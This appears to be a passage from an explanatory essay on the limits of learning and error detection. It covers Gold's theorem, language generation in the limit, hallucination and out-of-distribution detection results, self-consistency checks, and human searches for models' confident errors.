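No learner can succeed in all of these worlds. Suppose we show a learner 0, 1, 2 and so on until it guesses W₀. It must do so eventually, or it would fail in W₀. We then show it −1 and carry on with higher numbers until it guesses W₁, then show it −2, and so on. If at some stage the learner never makes the guess we are waiting for, it fails in the world whose numbers we are showing it. Otherwise, we end up showing it every integer. The true world is then W∞, and the learner fails because it never stops changing its guess.

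Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a general form of the argument that works for any family with an endless chain of growing languages and one more language that contains exactly the strings in the chain. The argument covers every learner, including ones that no computer could run. A learner might treat the long absence of −1 as a sign that −1 is false, but −1 may turn up later.

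Johnson also explains that the theorem is about the difficulty of telling a language apart from others in its family. People often mistake it for a claim that some languages are too complex to learn, but if English is the only possibility, a learner that always guesses English succeeds, however complex English is. In 1980 Dana Angluin found that a learner can succeed only if every language in the family has a finite sample of strings that rules out all the smaller languages inside it. W∞ has no such sample, because any finite set of integers also fits inside some Wₙ.

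Some infinite families meet Angluin's condition. In one, the first language is the positive multiples of 1, the second is the positive multiples of 2, and so on. A learner that always guesses the positive multiples of the smallest number it has seen will be right once the smallest number in the language has appeared.

Identifying a language is much easier with labels that show which strings belong to it. According to Gold's abstract, as reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, correct strings alone are not enough to identify even the regular languages, a simple class that includes the language of "all strings of even length". If the learner is also told which strings don't belong, it can identify any language in the much larger class of context-sensitive languages.

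Johnson doubts that Gold's theorem limits children, who learn to speak in ordinary surroundings, not from an opponent who presents sentences in the worst possible order. He compares it to Gödel's first theorem, which shows that no accurate calculator can produce every truth of arithmetic, a limit that does not affect the sums people do with calculators.

### Producing truths without identifying the world

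Suppose the learner only has to produce true statements it hasn't seen before, without naming the true world. In our example, it can easily do this by naming the number one higher than the largest so far, which is true in every world. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that some method works for every countable family of infinite languages, meaning every family whose languages can be put in a list.

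An obvious method is to go down the list and produce strings from the first language that fits the examples. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes this as natural at first sight. It fails if a language higher on the list contains all the true strings and some false ones too, because no correct example will ever rule that language out. A better method has three steps:

1. After t examples, take the first t languages on the list and cross out any that lack one of the examples.
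2. Keep a remaining language only if every remaining language above it on the list contains it.
3. Produce a new string from the last language kept.

After enough examples, every language above the true one that lacks a true string has gone. The languages still above it all contain the true language, so step 2 keeps it. Any language kept from further down must lie inside the true one, so step 3 now produces only true strings. (A program can compare two infinite languages on only finitely many strings at a time, so the full proof takes more care.)

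Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that a fixed number of examples is enough for generation if the family of languages is finite. Identification can still take longer. Suppose the language is either "all strings" or "all strings of even length". A learner that has seen a million strings, all of even length, can't be sure which language it is, but it can safely produce more strings of even length.

A learner that avoids all errors by naming ever higher numbers will never produce −7, even in worlds where −7 is true. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this with mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of valid outputs. So a model could avoid every false statement and still leave out many true ones, without any way to tell which.

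Later algorithms miss less of the language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei produces at least half of the true language, measured by density, for every countable family of languages. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the examples may use up the other half.

Panigrahi and colleagues also study learners that may keep making errors forever, as long as their long-run error rate stays at or below some limit. For every limit above zero, they find a family of languages on which a learner can achieve that error rate but no lower one. On another family, no learner is guaranteed to produce even one correct string. All these families are uncountable, and there are only countably many programs, so each family must include languages that no program can recognise. Nothing suggests that the truths people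 ask about form such a language.

### Detecting false statements

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, add a language model to Gold's theory. A detector sees true strings as before and can check whether the model produces any given string. It must eventually settle on the right answer to a single question, whether the model ever produces a false string. If K is the set of true strings and G is the set of strings that the model produces, the question is whether

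$$G\subseteq K.$$

In our example, suppose the model produces every integer, so it makes errors in every world except W∞. We show the detector 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reports a hallucination, then −1 and higher numbers until it reports one again, and so on. If at some stage it never reports one, it is wrong about the world whose numbers we are showing it. Otherwise the true world is W∞, and the detector keeps reporting hallucinations that don't exist.

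Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from correct examples is possible for exactly the countable families in which identification is possible. If a learner can identify the true language, a detector can check more and more of the model's output against the learner's current guess. Conversely, a detector can be used to identify the true language. We run it on each language in the family, as if that language were the output of a model. The correct examples rule out any language that lacks a true string, and the detector rules out any that contains a false one. The first language that survives both tests is eventually the true one.

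The paper gives the family of multiples as one for which no detector exists. This is a slip, because a learner can identify those languages from the smallest number it has seen, but the error doesn't affect the theorem.

Now suppose the detector receives every integer with a label, "true" or "false". If the true world is W₅, the label "false" on −6 eventually appears. The model produces −6, so the detector can then report a hallucination. If the true world is W∞, no such label appears, so a detector that reports nothing until it finds an error is always correct. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this method works for every countable family.

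Karbasi and colleagues conclude that a detector needs labelled errors, and that this helps explain why training on human ratings has been so useful. The conclusion is plausible, but the theorem gives it only limited support. The detector in the proof recognises an error only after someone has labelled that statement as false, so people would have to check every statement the model might make. Human raters label a tiny fraction of these, and the model has to generalise from those labels, which the proof doesn't cover. The paper leaves open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong.

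Even with perfect labels, the detector can never declare the model free of errors, because after a million labels without a mistake, the next may reveal one. The definition is also a problem to apply to real models, which give every string a probability above zero. Taken literally, it then puts every string in G, so every model hallucinates. We would have to choose a cut-off probability, such as one in a billion, below which an output doesn't count.

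The negative result is also weaker for facts than for grammar. A correct English sentence doesn't show that some other string is ungrammatical, but the true statement "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" shows that "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is an error. Suppose that in every possible world, exactly one of each statement and its denial is true. Then one world's truths can't include all of another's plus some extra ones, because the other world's truths already include the denial of each extra statement. A learner with a list of possible worlds can therefore pick the first one that fits the examples so far, and it will eventually find the right one. By Karbasi and colleagues' theorem, a detector then needs only true statements as examples.

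This works only if every true denial appears in the data. People often write down denials of popular misconceptions, but hardly anyone writes that a particular stranger's birthday is not 3 July. The data may therefore give a model plenty of help recognising common errors but almost no help recognising claims it has made up.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The X-ray program could avoid misdiagnosing a disease absent from its training data if it could flag images that differ from those it was trained on. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection.

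Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data. One obstacle is overlap. Suppose 10% of the familiar X-rays look exactly like those of patients with a new virus, and the program otherwise makes no mistakes. Let α be the share of patients who have the virus. If the program accepts the ambiguous images as familiar, its error rate is α. If it flags them as unfamiliar, the rate is 0.1(1 − α). Accepting is better when α is below about 9%, and flagging is better above that. Because the training images include no virus patients, the program can't tell which choice is better.

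Fang and colleagues express the difficulty as a condition that must hold for every α if learning is to be possible:

$$\min_h R_\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)\min_h R_{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\min_h R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

Here h is any rule the program might use, and R_in, R_out and R_α are its error rates on familiar inputs, on unfamiliar inputs and overall. In the example, the right-hand side is zero because one rule handles every familiar image correctly and another flags every virus patient. No single rule does both, so the left-hand side is above zero.

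Removing the overlap isn't enough to make detection learnable. For standard neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that if all we know is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images of a fixed size meet this condition, but that helps little in practice. There are about 10²³⁶ possible images of 28 by 28 pixels, even if each pixel is only black or white, and without further assumptions an image the program hasn't seen may be familiar or unfamiliar.

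Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find more room for success by allowing the number of examples to depend on the case. Their main results are:

| Assumption | Can a detector succeed with enough examples? | Is a number fixed in advance enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide | Not always | Not always |
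| They are more than a distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| They never coincide, and one of the two groups is spread smoothly | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| They never coincide, and the familiar inputs are spread over a region without dents or holes | Yes | No |

For the second row, the program accepts any input within τ of a training example and flags everything else. If unfamiliar inputs are always more than τ away from familiar ones, it never accepts an unfamiliar input. At first it also flags many familiar inputs, but these false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region.

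The argument depends mostly on the assumption about τ, which the training data can't confirm because they contain no unfamiliar inputs. Fang and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ clearly in content and style, as handwritten digits differ from colour photographs. Detection may be impossible when the two look similar, and a new lung disease could easily look like the familiar cases.

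*GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any detector and any source of familiar inputs, some source of unfamiliar inputs makes the detector no better than guessing. To see why, suppose half of all inputs are unfamiliar. If the detector accepts at least one input, let all the unfamiliar inputs be identical to that one. The detector misses every one of them, so it is right at most half the time. If it accepts nothing, it is wrong about all the familiar inputs. As with other no-free-lunch theorems, we can expect better only if we have some reason to think that the unfamiliar inputs we meet in practice won't be like this.

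### Why a dog can pass for a cat

Distances between images also depend on which features a network has learned. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs using a standard detector, which flags images whose internal features lie far from those of the training images.

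Researchers usually measure detectors by their AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The detector scored 0.537 on the dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so it hadn't learned the features that separate them.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and gave a simple classifier their internal features for both familiar and unfamiliar images. The classifier had an advantage over any real detector, which doesn't see the unfamiliar images beforehand. On difficult image sets, even this classifier couldn't fully separate the two groups, so no detector that relies on those features could either.

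The features contained some useful information that was hard to find. When the researchers limited the distance measure to the most informative features, its score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the features that helped detect one set of unfamiliar images made the detector worse on others, so nobody could choose the right features without knowing what kind of image to expect.

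A detector that relies on the network's uncertainty has a different weakness. A network that can distinguish only cars from trucks may be very confident that a dog is a truck if the dog has the features it uses to recognise trucks. It may also be uncertain about a familiar vehicle that looks like both a car and a truck. Li and colleagues argue that larger models, combinations of several models and an extra "unseen" category don't solve the problem either.

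*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that a detector trained without labels is certain to fail if the features it learns are unrelated to the labels that define what is familiar. For example, a network might summarise X-rays by the patient's size and position, which carry no information about a new disease.

Garov and Chaudhuri point out that detectors nevertheless work reasonably well on many standard tests. They suggest that the test data may have convenient properties, such as a clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The rarity of unfamiliar inputs is a further difficulty in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, fewer than one flag in 100 is correct, and doctors may soon start ignoring the flags.

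### Asking the same question again

A language model can produce a warning of another kind, because people can ask it the same question several times. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. If a model picks dates at random, the chance that three answers agree is

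$$\frac{1}{365^2}\approx\frac{1}{133{,}000},$$

so comparing the answers exposes nearly all guesses of this kind.

Agreement doesn't show that an answer is right, however. In an example from *The Detectability Gap* (2026), two language models, LLaDA and Dream, each answered the same question about Dickens three times. Dream gave three different wrong answers, while LLaDA gave the same wrong answer, "Bleak House", every time. Comparing each model's answers would have revealed Dream's error but not LLaDA's.

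A method called semantic entropy turns the comparison into a number. It groups the repeated answers by meaning and calculates

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Dream's three answers give about 1.58 bits, the most that three answers can give. LLaDA's give 0, the same as three correct answers to an easy question.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested several detectors on questions about scientists. Models often got these questions wrong even though they could state both relevant facts when asked for each one separately. The table gives AUROC scores for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The last column covers only questions for which the researchers had confirmed that the model could state both facts.

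| Method | What it examines | All questions | Both facts available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | 0.528 | 0.518 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Repeated answers | 0.580 | 0.593 |
| SAPLMA | The model's internal activity | 0.657 | 0.671 |
| MiniCheck, better version | Profiles of the scientists | 0.987 | 0.926 |

Repeating the questions was little better than guessing. The model's internal activity held somewhat more information, and the best method using it scored 0.730 when both facts were available. SAPLMA learns from sentences that people have labelled true or false, so its advantage fits the theory, but a single comparison is weak evidence.

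MiniCheck did far better because it could read full profiles of the scientists after the model had answered. This shows that a program can find the errors if it has a reliable source, but not that the model could have found them unaided. The questions also came from a set on which models tend to fail in a particular way, and the model dates from 2024, so we can't infer from the scores how often current models make undetectable errors.

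Comparing answers works better in other settings. In the open-rubric experiment, for example, it improved every model's score when each error lost the model a point. It helps with errors that vary from one attempt to the next, which may be common even if stable errors remain.

### When the checkers share the errors

A language model can also check another model's answers. Karbasi and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which language models were much worse than people at spotting hallucinations, and others in which a little human feedback helped models considerably. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap between models and people may be quite different today.

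Such checkers are hard to evaluate because somebody has to decide which answers were wrong. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared carefully corrected labels with several kinds of faulty ones. When a language model had supplied the labels, detectors built on language models scored too high. A likely reason is that the models make similar mistakes, so a detector will probably miss the same errors as the labeller, and the test will count those misses as correct judgements.

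Training on faulty labels also made detectors do worse on the corrected test, especially when the training adjusted the whole model instead of just adding examples to the prompt. The theorem about labelled errors assumes that every label is right, and for difficult questions this may be the hardest condition to meet.

### People who hunt for confident errors

Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* explains why confident errors are hard to catch. Many systems ask a person to check only the cases where the model is uncertain. If a hospital sends a doctor only the X-rays that its model classifies with low confidence, nobody checks the ones it misreads with 99% confidence.

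A well-calibrated program can still miss a gap, because calibration is an average and doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose the program gives 10,000 diagnoses with 99% confidence, and 100 of them are wrong. It is perfectly calibrated at that level, since 99% of these diagnoses are right. But the 100 patients it misdiagnosed may be all the patients with the new virus.

One way to find such errors is to pay people to look for them. In *Beat the Machine*, an early study from 2011, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost asked workers to search for cases that a model would get wrong, and paid them more when the model was more confident in its mistake. The reward encouraged workers to try cases unlike those in the existing data. Many confident errors lie close together in blind spots, so finding one often leads to others. Later methods automate part of the search by grouping similar inputs and sending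 people to check the groups where confident errors have already turned up.

*Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes the CATS4ML challenge of 2020, which invited the public to look for photographs that leading image classifiers labelled wrongly. The organisers reasoned that ordinary test sets contain too few of the ambiguous scenes common in real life, so a model can do well on the tests and still fail in ways that nobody has noticed.

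In all these searches, people, not the model, found the gaps. This matches economists' models of unawareness, in which someone else has to describe what a person is missing. But a model can learn from the results, and another model could do some of the searching, as long as it has different gaps.

### What a test can find

A test with an answer key contains only questions its makers thought of and believe they can mark. It can reveal a model's unknown unknowns, such as a misconception the model states confidently, but only those that were already known unknowns for the testers. The same limit applies to tests of whether a model declines unanswerable questions, because the testers had to recognise that the questions were unanswerable. A model may learn to decline those and still answer confidently when a question is unanswerable for a reason nobody has considered.

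Paid hunts can turn up errors that the testers didn't foresee, but they can't show how common these are. If workers find 500 confident errors in a week, the model may be bad or the workers may be skilful. To estimate a rate, we have to check a random sample of the answers that the model gives in real use. If 300 randomly chosen answers contain no errors, we can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of seeing no errors would be

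$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.05.$$

To show in the same way that the rate is below one in a million, someone would have to check about three million answers.

Checking a random sample reveals only the errors that doctors can recognise, so it won't reveal the new virus if they also mistake it for pneumonia. A hospital that keeps its old X-rays can at least recheck them once doctors have identified the virus, and count how many patients the program misdiagnosed while the doctors agreed with it.
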